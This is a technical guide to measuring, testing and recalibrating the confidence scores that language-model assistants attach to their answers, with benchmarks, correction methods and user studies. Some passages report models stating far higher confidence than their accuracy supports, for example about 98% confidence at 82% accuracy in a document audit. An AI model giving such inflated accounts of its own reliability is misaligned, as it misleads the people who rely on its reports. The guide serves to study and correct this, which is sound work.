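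Agreement between samples is misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. A popular misconception may appear in all ten replies and score 100%. *DECK* (2026), a classification of false answers by their consistency and confidence, calls such errors entrenched. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all come from a model with the same training. A builder who expects many questions that trigger these errors needs to check answers against an outside source.

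### Probes and further training

A team with access to a model's weights can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) measured accuracy by having models answer each question 50 times. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a probe that computes one weighted sum explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. Running such a probe takes almost no compute, and it can produce a score before the model has written a word. Most of the effort goes into collecting graded answers. A probe also works only on the model it was trained for, and it may predict poorly when users ask about new subjects.

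The most expensive option is to train the model to state calibrated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer stated with confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one. This reward equals the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the squared error that the Brier score averages, so the training favours right answers as well as accurate scores.

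On factual questions, the training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a score equal to the trained model's accuracy would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had not simply learned to give every answer a low score.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version that writes a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. Together with a probe, the marker triggered a document search for 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) without the training. The marker suits a system that can act on doubt before it replies, but the final score is more useful to a reader who sees only the finished answer.

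### Long answers with many claims

All these methods are less reliable when an answer contains many claims. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. Displaying "35%" would make a mostly correct answer look unreliable, while displaying "90%" wouldn't show which claims to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe confidence in open-ended text as an unsolved problem, partly because there is no single correct wording whose probability one could measure.

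Current scores are weak at the level of individual claims, which limits the obvious remedy of scoring each claim separately. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on long answers with exactly one correct form. The tasks included multiplying two matrices and listing every word of a certain kind in a passage, so software could grade every item without a human or a model as judge. For many models, the AUC within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.70, which is often little better than chance.

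An AUC calculated over all answers together can hide this weakness. A score may get a high AUC because items in easy answers receive higher values than items in hard ones, even though it doesn't distinguish right items from wrong ones within an answer. A team that wants to mark doubtful passages should calculate the AUC within each answer and then average the results. It should also consider scoring larger units, because in the same study scores distinguished right from wrong significantly better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single items.

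Scores from token probabilities beat stated confidence on both calibration and ranking in these tests. Reasoning models made far fewer errors than similar models without reasoning and had a lower ECE, but their AUC was 23% lower on average. Their better calibration came from their higher accuracy, and their remaining errors were harder to spot.

Errors in a long answer aren't independent. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues edited earlier items in a simple DNA-copying task. Adding errors lowered accuracy on later items more than correcting errors raised it. A low score early in an answer is therefore a reason to doubt what follows. However, these tasks are artificial, and a biography or legal summary has many acceptable wordings, which makes both grading and confidence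 scoring harder.

*DECK* outlines how sampling could work for such texts. The software splits the answer into single claims, generates further answers to the same question, and scores each claim by the share of those answers that contain or imply it. Checking 20 claims against ten further answers takes 200 comparisons. *DECK* does not test the method on long answers and says that matching claims across reworded answers is an open problem. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains the model to reason in separate claims, attach a confidence to each, and leave out the doubtful ones.

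### How well recent models do

Most tests of recent models use stated confidence, because closed models offer little else. ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, ran each of its 200 private questions three times on each of 15 models. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that only an eyewitness could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Brier scores ranged from a best of 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to a worst of 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875. Developers have released newer models since the tests described here.

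A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, and assigning 70.5% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.208. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143. Compared with these constants, the volunteer's confidence scores cut the error by half, and Gemini's cut it by a little over a quarter.

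Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort, and 0.121 at high effort. Newer models were not always better. Flash-Lite, one of Google's latest models in the test, did worse than the company's previous generation.

Results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to work with documents. In the September audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked agents from six companies 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. When the folder held only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in every one of its 123 answers. On an easier quiz about charts, it was right 97% of the time and again stated 98% confidence on average, so its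 stated confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the task.

The confidence scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 came much closer to its actual accuracy. With only the relevant documents in the folder, the answers it scored from 90 to 100% had a mean confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% were right. With irrelevant documents added, mean confidence in that range was 93.5%, and 88.9% were right. But even without the irrelevant documents, only 13 of the 20 answers it scored from 80 to 89% were right.

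The audit probably overstates the errors somewhat, because its grading software rejected some correct answers for their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". When the folder included irrelevant documents, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of the answers graded wrong. Provisional regrading reduces that share to about half, which is still large.

A score can be far too high and still be useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model then tried to prove or disprove the 87 that remained after an audit, and the proof checker Lean verified its successes.

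| Stated chance | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's mean estimated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved only 9 of the 87 conjectures, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% every time. The scores were better at ranking the conjectures. The AUC was 0.714, and the success rate was more than three times as high among the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more as among the rest. A mathematician could use these scores to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. The evidence for the ranking comes from only nine successes, some with related proofs. The scores also forecast whether an attempt will succeed, which is a different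 task from judging an answer already on the screen.

Question difficulty affects calibration across models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026), a preregistered test of 11 somewhat older models, found a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easy science and reading questions. A single average can hide these opposite errors, so a team should look at easy and hard questions separately. In one task, models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years, which the researchers could calculate exactly from life tables. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models stated a 34% chance, but the true chance was about 10%. Reasoning models were better calibrated on this task overall, with a mean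 ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for chat models.

### Why stated confidence goes wrong

One cause of overconfidence is that chat models give an answer a higher score when it is presented as their own. In the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the difference averaged 16 points with P(True), 18 points with a percentage and 27 points with a phrase. The software can correct this with a small change to the prompt, presenting the answer as the user's when it asks for the score.

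That change improved calibration in their test, but the test favoured any method that lowers confidence, since three of every four answers were wrong. In a product whose answers are mostly right, the same change might turn overconfidence into underconfidence. A team should try both versions on graded answers.

A model's stated confidence may measure something other than whether its answer is correct. Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence, and only then told them to choose between submitting the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUC was 0.13 for scores on a labelled scale, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities.

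The model may simply submit an answer whenever its stated confidence is high enough, so Kumaran removed the part of that confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model submitted the answer, but was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was correct. Reasoning models also showed this gap. A stated 95% may therefore mainly indicate that the model would submit the answer, while a reader takes it as the chance that the answer is correct.

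Miao and Ungar trained two probes on the internal states of small open models, one to predict accuracy and the other to predict the confidence that the model would state, then compared the probes' directions. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04. The model contained information about accuracy but used something else when it stated its confidence. The stated confidence may still be useful, because two quantities with unrelated directions can rise and fall together from one question to the next.

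The same researchers compared prompts that asked only for confidence with prompts that asked the model to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply. For each type, they measured how similar the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases was to the difference between accurate and inaccurate ones. The similarity reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. This is another reason to ask for the score in a separate call, although the researchers tested models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

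### Shifts during a conversation

A model's confidence score can change when users ask follow-up questions, even if the facts stay the same. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models questions and followed each with four neutral requests, such as asking the model to elaborate or explain its reasoning. From the first turn to the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not change, and GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points, which could be chance. Most of Claude's decline came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, all three models' confidence stayed near 100%.

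With only 15 questions per model, the study can show that models differ but not by how much. Its calibration figures are harder to trust. When Harshavardhan put the same questions to Gemini in separate sessions, the ECE fell from 0.327 in the first to 0.005 in the second. Separate sessions share no memory, so a change that large suggests a scoring fault. The reported rise for GPT-5.2 from 0.355 to 0.629 over five turns needs the same caution, especially because a third of the questions had no single right answer.

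*Not One Belief* (2026) compared several confidence signals in dialogues. P(True) was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones at both turns. It hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed, and changed mainly when the dialogue introduced a competing answer. Stated confidence changed mostly in one small model, where it followed the number of turns rather than the evidence.

A builder can avoid much of this by scoring each answer in a fresh call that contains the question, the answer and only as much of the conversation as the question needs to make sense. If a later turn changes the answer, the software should calculate a new score.

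### Choosing by access and type of answer

The table is a starting point. Its first column applies to most closed models and to reasoning models whose token probabilities are missing or uninformative.

| Type of answer | Text only | Token probabilities | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed options or labels | Stated confidence in a separate call; agreement among samples if the stated numbers hardly vary | Probability share of the chosen option | The same share, or a probe |
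| Short free answer | Agreement among about ten samples | P(True) | A probe, or training for stated confidence |
| Long answer with many claims | Agreement for each claim, on the claims that matter most | P(True) for each claim, or token scores for each line | Training for a confidence on each claim |

The recommendations for long answers are the least certain. No test described here has compared P(True) with agreement claim by claim, and agreement may require too much sampling to be practical for more than a few important claims, such as a dose or a deadline.

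A team should test at least two candidates on the same graded answers and prefer the one with the higher AUC, even if its percentages are further off, because a recalibration map can correct the percentages but can't improve the ranking. For the invented assistant with 1,000 questions, a new method has to beat an AUC of 0.66 by enough to justify its cost. If stated confidence is the only affordable option and gives nearly every answer the same number, the team has no usable score yet. In that case, pointing the reader to the sources of individual claims in a long answer is better than printing one percentage for the whole.

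## Testing and correcting the score on your own questions

A confidence score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a percentage. The correct percentages depend on the model, the prompt and the questions, so a team can't take them from published results. It has to grade a sample of its own assistant's answers, compare the scores with the grades, and fit a recalibration map to correct the difference.

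### Building the test set

The questions should be a random sample of what users ask, taken from the product's logs or, before launch, from a pilot. Rare topics where errors could do serious harm, such as drug doses, need extra questions. The team should report the results for those questions separately, because adding them to the main sample would change its mix of easy and hard questions.

Someone then determines the correct answer to each question, preferably before seeing the model's. For their benchmark, ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculated the answers to mathematics questions directly and checked the others against primary sources. They also kept the questions private so that no model could learn them in training. A second language model can grade more cheaply, but Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*,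 warn that its grades may differ from people's. A team that uses one should have people grade part of the same sample.

Even well-known test sets have flaws. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The correct option came first in every question, so always choosing the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 24.8%.

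The team should run the questions through the deployed system, with the same model version, prompt, reasoning setting and documents, because small changes in wording can matter. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked language models to state the probability that another model's answer was correct. When they rephrased the request without changing its meaning, the share of replies with no readable score varied from 2% to 11%. The team should count missing scores and refusals, not just drop them. Models may refuse hard questions more often, which would make the remaining answers look too good.

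Before anyone looks at the results, the team randomly divides the questions into a fitting set and a final-check set. Rephrasings of one question, and questions about the same document, belong in the same set. Otherwise the final check would partly repeat the fitting data. If the team changes the map after seeing the final check, it needs new questions to check the revised map.

The last step is to group the fitting answers by score and plot accuracy against score. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it, as all three do in the invented set of 1,000 answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* notes that the plot doesn't show how many answers are in each group, so the team should print the number beside each point.

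### How many answers a band needs

The accuracy of a band is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on the number of answers. For a band of n answers with accuracy q, the 95% margin is approximately

margin = 1.96 · √(q(1 − q) / n)

With 100 answers at 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points in either direction. With 400 answers it is about 4 points, so halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

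In the invented set, the margins of error are 3 points for the band marked 95%, 6 points for the band marked 80% and 10 points for the band marked 60%. The true accuracy of the 60% band could be anywhere from 38% to 58%. The team can conclude that a score of 60% is probably too high, but can't tell by how much.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 100 questions three times gives 300 answers but not the precision of 300 questions, because a model often repeats its mistakes. Asking many questions about one document causes the same problem.

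### How the choice of bands changes the ECE

Wide bands can hide errors. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence score of 90%, another 100 have a score of 70%, and 80 in each group are right. With a separate band for each group, both bands are off by 10 points and the ECE is 0.10. With one band for all 200 answers, the mean score and the accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is 0.

Narrow bands instead inflate the ECE, because each band holds fewer answers and chance deviations don't cancel out when the ECE adds up absolute differences. A perfectly calibrated score of 80% would show an ECE of about 0.03 on average with 100 answers per band, and about 0.06 with 25. A team should therefore compare two scores only with similar bands and the same number of answers, and report the bands and the number of answers with the result.

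Models round the confidence they state. In the task about age at death, 91% of the percentages that chat models gave Michael and colleagues were multiples of five, so many answers lie exactly on the edge of a band. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* puts a score of 90% in the band from 80 to 90, while Michael and colleagues plot it in the band from 90 to 100. It is simpler to give each common value its own band and merge rare values with their neighbours.

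If scores vary continuously, dividing them into bands with equal numbers of answers avoids nearly empty bands. A team can also repeat the calculation with different bands to see whether its conclusion changes. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, did this and found that the models ranked in the same order.

### Splitting the results by topic and difficulty

A map that is right on average can be badly wrong on one topic. Fedorova and colleagues used P(True) to score answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on four sets of questions. On PopQA, which has short factual questions, 21% of the answers were right. One map for all the questions cut the Brier score from 0.382 to 0.148, but scores in the worst topic were typically off by about 66 points. Adding corrections for each topic reduced that error to about 30 points and the Brier score to 0.114. Some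 topics contained only about 1% of the questions, so part of the error in the worst topic is probably due to chance.

Topic corrections can also improve discrimination, which a single map can't do. If the assistant is weak on tax law, a topic correction can move a tax answer scored 90% below a geography answer scored 80%. On the MMLU exam questions, one map for all topics gave a Brier score of 0.137, barely better than the 0.139 from giving every answer the overall accuracy as its score. Topic corrections lowered it to 0.127.

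Fedorova and colleagues lowered it further, to 0.112, by also grouping answers according to the model's written reasoning. Among computer-security answers with topic-corrected scores between 70% and 80%, the mean score was 76.1% and the accuracy 74.7%, so the scores looked calibrated. But where the reasoning included more than one serious candidate answer, only 50.0% of the final answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The two groups total only 87 answers, but the difference is far larger than chance would explain. A team can use this method only if the provider makes the reasoning available.

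The team also needs to split results by difficulty, judged from something it knows before grading, such as the type of question or the number of documents involved. If the team calls a question hard because the model got it wrong, any confidence score will look too high on hard questions.

The same caution applies to *Safety-Flag*, where Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on benign ones. The gap shows that the model tends strongly to flag harmless texts. The software can't correct the two groups separately, because it doesn't know which texts are harmful, but it could use separate maps for texts the model flags and texts it passes.

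Splitting the answers by topic quickly leaves too few in each group. The measured accuracy for a topic with 100 answers has a margin of error of about 8 points, even before the team divides those answers into score bands. For small topics, it is better to compare only the mean score with the accuracy, and to fit a separate map only if the difference is well outside that margin.

### Four ways to correct a score

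The usual corrections need only the raw scores and the graded results. Two of them use the logit, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 into an unlimited scale, and the function σ, which reverses it:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)),  σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Method | Corrected score | Numbers to fit | Reasonable minimum of graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(s) / T) | One | A few dozen |
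| Platt scaling | σ(a · logit(s) + b) | Two | 100 to 200 |
| Isotonic regression | The step function with the smallest squared error that never falls as s rises | One per step | A few hundred |
| Binning | Correct answers in the band / all answers in the band | One per band | 100 per band, preferably 400 |

Temperature scaling moves all scores towards 50% if the temperature T is above 1 and away from it if T is below 1. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down. For both methods, the software chooses the parameter values that make the graded results most probable. Isotonic regression starts from the observed accuracies and merges neighbouring scores whenever the higher score has the lower accuracy.

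Applied to the invented set, the methods give these corrected scores:

| Score shown | Temperature (T = 2.1) | Platt (a = 0.66, b = −0.45) | Isotonic regression or binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 80% | 66% | 61% | 60% |
| 60% | 55% | 45% | 48% |

Temperature scaling can't bring the lowest score down to 48%, because no value of T moves a score across 50%. Shen showed that this limit is serious for models that state high confidence but are mostly wrong. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions. If every score stays above 50%, its ECE must be at least 0.276. The best temperature left the ECE at 0.283, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060.

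Shen fitted each map on 200 questions and tested it on others. Platt scaling and isotonic regression lowered the ECE in 21 of 22 combinations of model and task. In the exception, the ECE was only 0.023 before correction, which left little room for improvement. Isotonic regression reduced the number of different scores from an average of 20 to about five, and in the worst cases to one. That loses some of the ranking, while Platt scaling keeps every distinction as long as a is positive.

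Other comparisons also favour Platt scaling when data are limited. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a test on four combinations of small models and question sets, with half of the data used for fitting and half for testing. Platt scaling left an ECE of 0.008 to 0.036, compared with 0.054 to 0.078 for isotonic regression and as much as 0.304 for temperature scaling. Binning raised the ECE in one case, from 0.176 to 0.232. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), binning and isotonic regression did about as well as Platt scaling when the fitting sets were larger, and temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

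Fewer answers may be enough if many of them are wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, corrected token-probability scores on mathematics problems and saw large improvements with 50 graded answers. The hardest problem set needed the fewest answers, because a small sample from an easy set contains too few errors to show how overconfident the model is. They suggest selecting more wrong answers for the fitting set. If a team does this without weighting the answers to restore the true share of errors, the corrected scores will be too low.

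In Platt and temperature scaling, a stated confidence of 100% has an infinite logit, so the software has to replace it with a slightly lower value, such as 99%, and use the same value in fitting and display. The team should also check the fitted a. If it is close to zero, all answers get nearly the same score, and if it is negative, the ranking is reversed. Either result means the raw score is uninformative or the sample is too small. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on 24 answers, a fell almost to zero in a fifth of the cases.

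### What a correction repairs

Binning suits the invented set because its score has only three values. The team replaces 95% with 82%, 80% with 60%, and 60% with 48%. On the fitting data, the ECE falls from 0.15 to 0 and the Brier score falls from 0.209 to 0.186, which is now better than the 0.202 from showing 72% for every answer. The scores now match the accuracy on this data, but the AUC stays at 0.66, so they separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

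Binning sets each score equal to the observed accuracy in its bin, so an ECE of 0 on the fitting data is not evidence of good calibration. On a second set of 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03. A value of that size in the final check is therefore no cause for concern, but a value of 0.10 would mean something is wrong with the map or the two sets differ.

A correction can greatly reduce the ECE and still leave a useless score. Ahir (2026), in *IDRAAK*, tested five systems, three of them built on GPT-4o-mini, on whether the second sentence of a pair preserved the meaning of the first. On 700 pairs in seven languages, the raw ECE ranged from 0.120 to 0.464. Platt scaling brought it below 0.02 for all five. But the systems were right only 51% to 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, so printing "51%" under every answer would have given a similar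 ECE.

Ahir's figures may also be too optimistic. Isotonic regression has an ECE of 0.000 in every row, as one would expect if Ahir fitted and tested it on the same pairs, and the paper gives no sizes for separate fitting and test sets. The test in *Wired for Overconfidence* is better evidence that Platt scaling can produce corrections this large on new questions of the same kind.

### Whether a correction survives a change of subject

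A correction fitted on one subject often does not work on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this with eight small models and eight subjects, including arithmetic, programming and reading comprehension. They fitted corrections on one subject and applied them to another, in all 448 combinations. Platt scaling gave a worse Brier score than the raw confidence in 34% of them. When they instead fitted temperature scaling on 16 graded answers from the new subject, the score was worse in only 9%.

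The difference between 34% and 9% reflects both the scaling method and the source of the fitting data. Platt scaling gave worse results in 34% of cases when fitted on another subject and in 12% when fitted on the same subject. For temperature scaling, the figures were 13% and 9%. Each test used only 24 questions, so chance explains some of the failures. Still, a team with very few answers on a new subject is better off with temperature scaling, which fits one number, than with Platt scaling, which fits two.

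Reusing a calibration map from another subject was riskier for models whose raw scores were better. With four stronger models, Platt scaling fitted on another subject made the scores worse in 55% of cases, while using 16 answers from the new subject improved the Brier score by 0.118 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but one model is little evidence.

A map fitted on one set of questions can make scores worse on another if the model's accuracy differs greatly between them. Fedorova and colleagues fitted a map on PopQA, where 21% of answers were right, and applied it to MMLU, where 83% were right. It worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439. A map from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of similar exam questions, worked almost as well as one fitted on MMLU itself (0.142 against 0.137). Ma and colleagues found that it also matters whether the map comes from easier or harder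 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a map from easier mathematics problems improved the ECE on harder ones by up to 0.21, while a map from the harder problems worsened it on the easier ones by about 0.2.

A cut-off for accepting answers can fail in the same way. Shen set cut-offs on science questions so that no more than 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With the same cut-offs on TruthfulQA, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded that limit for all five models tested, in two cases by about 30 percentage points.

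A team can guarantee a good correction on a new subject only if it has graded answers from that subject or makes an assumption about how the subjects are related. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two subjects in which the questions and scores look identical, but 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Without graded answers, software must show the same number for both, so that number will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

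Recalibrating on about 100 graded answers can remove much of the calibration error on a new subject. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a method for scoring models that return only text. On subjects missing from the method's training data, the scores had an ECE of 0.271. Platt scaling on about 100 answers from the new subject reduced the ECE to 0.050, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.080. Recalibration did not restore the AUC, which was lower on new subjects.

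A team should therefore record which subjects its calibration map covers. When users start asking about other subjects, the software can withhold the score until the team has graded a sample of those questions. The team must also refit the map after a model update.

### Forecasts, judgments and other questions without a settled answer

The model has no way of knowing the answers to some questions, such as the eyewitness questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used. The team can test these questions like any others because the graders know the answers.

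A forecast can't be graded until its outcome is known, so the software should store the exact forecast, the displayed score, the date and a rule for what will count as correct. "Sales will improve" is too vague to grade, so the forecast should be more specific, such as "third-quarter sales will exceed second-quarter sales." Once the outcomes are known, the team can calculate the accuracy of each band and the Brier score as usual.

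Short-term forecasts resolve first, so an early test provides little information about the accuracy of forecasts for the next decade. Forecasts about the same event also provide less evidence than an equal number about unrelated events, because one surprise can make them all wrong. Some forecasts change the outcome. For example, a manager who reads that a project will probably be late may add staff and finish on time.

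In a few fields, a team can test forecasts without waiting for outcomes, as Michael and colleagues did with life tables. This works only where reliable statistics give the probability, and it tests forecasts about typical cases, not forecasts that use details about a particular person.

For judgments, such as whether a summary is fair, the team can replace "correct" with a result it can observe. It might ask five editors to review each summary and count how many accept it. Among summaries scored 80%, about 80% of the editors' verdicts should be favourable. The display must describe the score as the chance that an editor would accept the summary, because agreement among editors doesn't make the summary fair.

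Other questions have no results to test a score against. Nobody can observe whether sales would have risen if a company had cut its prices last year, and whether someone should accept a job depends partly on what that person values. The model will still write a percentage if asked, so the software should recognise such questions and leave the score out. It can still show scores for factual claims in the answer, such as the salary or the length of the commute.

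## Deciding whether to show a score that is still wrong

A confidence score can remain wrong after a team has tested and corrected it. The team may have too few graded answers, or users may ask about subjects that the recalibration map doesn't cover. The team can show the score anyway, show it with a warning, or use it without showing it to readers. The best choice depends on what readers do with a wrong score and what they would do if they saw no score.

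### What a wrong score does to decisions

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test, though it used photo recognition rather than a language model. Participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI system's choice, with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI answers so that 70% were right. People working alone got 65.1% of the photos right.

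The first experiment had 126 participants in three groups of 42. The AI was equally accurate for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below that average. Everyone judged ten practice photos and then 30 more, without learning which answers were right.

Most participants did not notice that the scores were wrong. After the practice photos, they were asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. In the group shown scores that were too low, 29% answered correctly, as did 26% of the group shown scores that were too high. Both figures are slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. These two groups' trust in the AI did not differ significantly from that of the group shown calibrated scores.

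The scores changed their decisions all the same:

| Average score | AI answers adopted | Misuse | Disuse | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

Misuse means switching to a wrong AI answer, and disuse means not switching to a right one. Overconfident scores significantly raised misuse, underconfident scores significantly raised disuse, and both significantly reduced the accuracy gain. Disuse is high even with calibrated scores because it includes photos where participants already had the right answer. Misuse seems to be measured as a share of all switches rather than of the AI's wrong answers.

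The rates can be converted into numbers of photos if we assume that people changed their answers only to match the AI. With calibrated scores, the average participant corrected about 5.7 of the 30 answers and changed 2.1 from right to wrong. With overconfident scores, participants corrected about as many, 5.6, but changed 3.5 from right to wrong. With underconfident scores, they changed only 1.5 from right to wrong but also corrected only 3.5, so scores that were too low prevented more corrections than errors.

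An average error of ten points in the scores removed 40 to 45% of the benefit of the advice. The raw scores in the invented set of 1,000 answers are further off, averaging 15 points too high. But participants in the experiment who saw wrong scores still did better than they had alone, and no group saw the AI answers without scores. The experiment therefore shows that calibrated scores are better than miscalibrated ones, but not whether miscalibrated scores are worse than none.

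### When high scores sit on wrong answers

Li and colleagues varied only the average level of the scores, whereas Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, varied which answers got high scores. Their 184 participants answered each of 20 difficult logic puzzles alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could revise their answer. The researchers had again scripted the advice, and half of it was right. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

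For eight puzzles, the label matched the result, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. For seven, the label was reversed. Accuracy rose by 20 points with matching labels and by 2 points with reversed ones. This comparison tests discrimination (whether right advice gets the higher label) more than calibration, although Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated".

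The labels most affected people who started with a wrong answer. They usually accepted right advice when its label was high and rejected it when the label was low. People who started with the right answer mostly kept it, even when wrong advice came with a high label. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result. The labels were also reversed on seven of the 20 puzzles, which makes them worse than most real scores.

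Participants rated advice with high labels as more useful than advice with low labels (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label was right made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). If a team asks users which display they prefer, it may therefore learn mainly that users like high scores.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which people make better decisions with a less accurate assistant if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough. But an assistant with a good overall AUC may still discriminate poorly when it disagrees with the user, which is when a score can change a decision. In the trivia matches that Gor and colleagues observed, the AI systems' confidence was close to chance at showing who was right when the AI and the human experts disagreed. A team should therefore calculate the AUC separately for disagreements.

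A miscalibrated score can also improve people's own calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with a 94% accurate image classifier, then judged new images without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts.

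Only the group shown the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, the reliability term of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Cautious scores may therefore suit a training tool for people who tend to be overconfident. The result doesn't support showing these scores in ordinary use, because the test measured people's performance after the classifier was removed.

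### Warning readers that the score is off

A team that knows its scores are too high could leave them unchanged and warn readers. Li and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with another 126 people. Before the practice photos, participants spent at least ten seconds on a page that said the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident and gave an example of what that meant. During practice they learned whether each of their final answers was right, and at the end, how accurate they and the AI had been. As before, they got no feedback on the 30 main photos.

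This time, 76% of the group with low scores and 74% of the group with high scores recognised the error. But they also trusted the AI's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as before. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident AI's answers was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment.

The warning did not significantly improve results. When scores were overconfident, accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Warned participants changed right answers to wrong ones on about 1.7 photos instead of 3.5, but they also corrected wrong answers on only 4.1 instead of 5.6. When scores were underconfident, accuracy rose by 7.0 points with the warning and 6.5 without it. The group with calibrated scores gained 12.5 points, significantly more than either the overconfident or the underconfident group.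 A team that knows the size of the error should therefore correct the score before showing it rather than rely on readers to do so.

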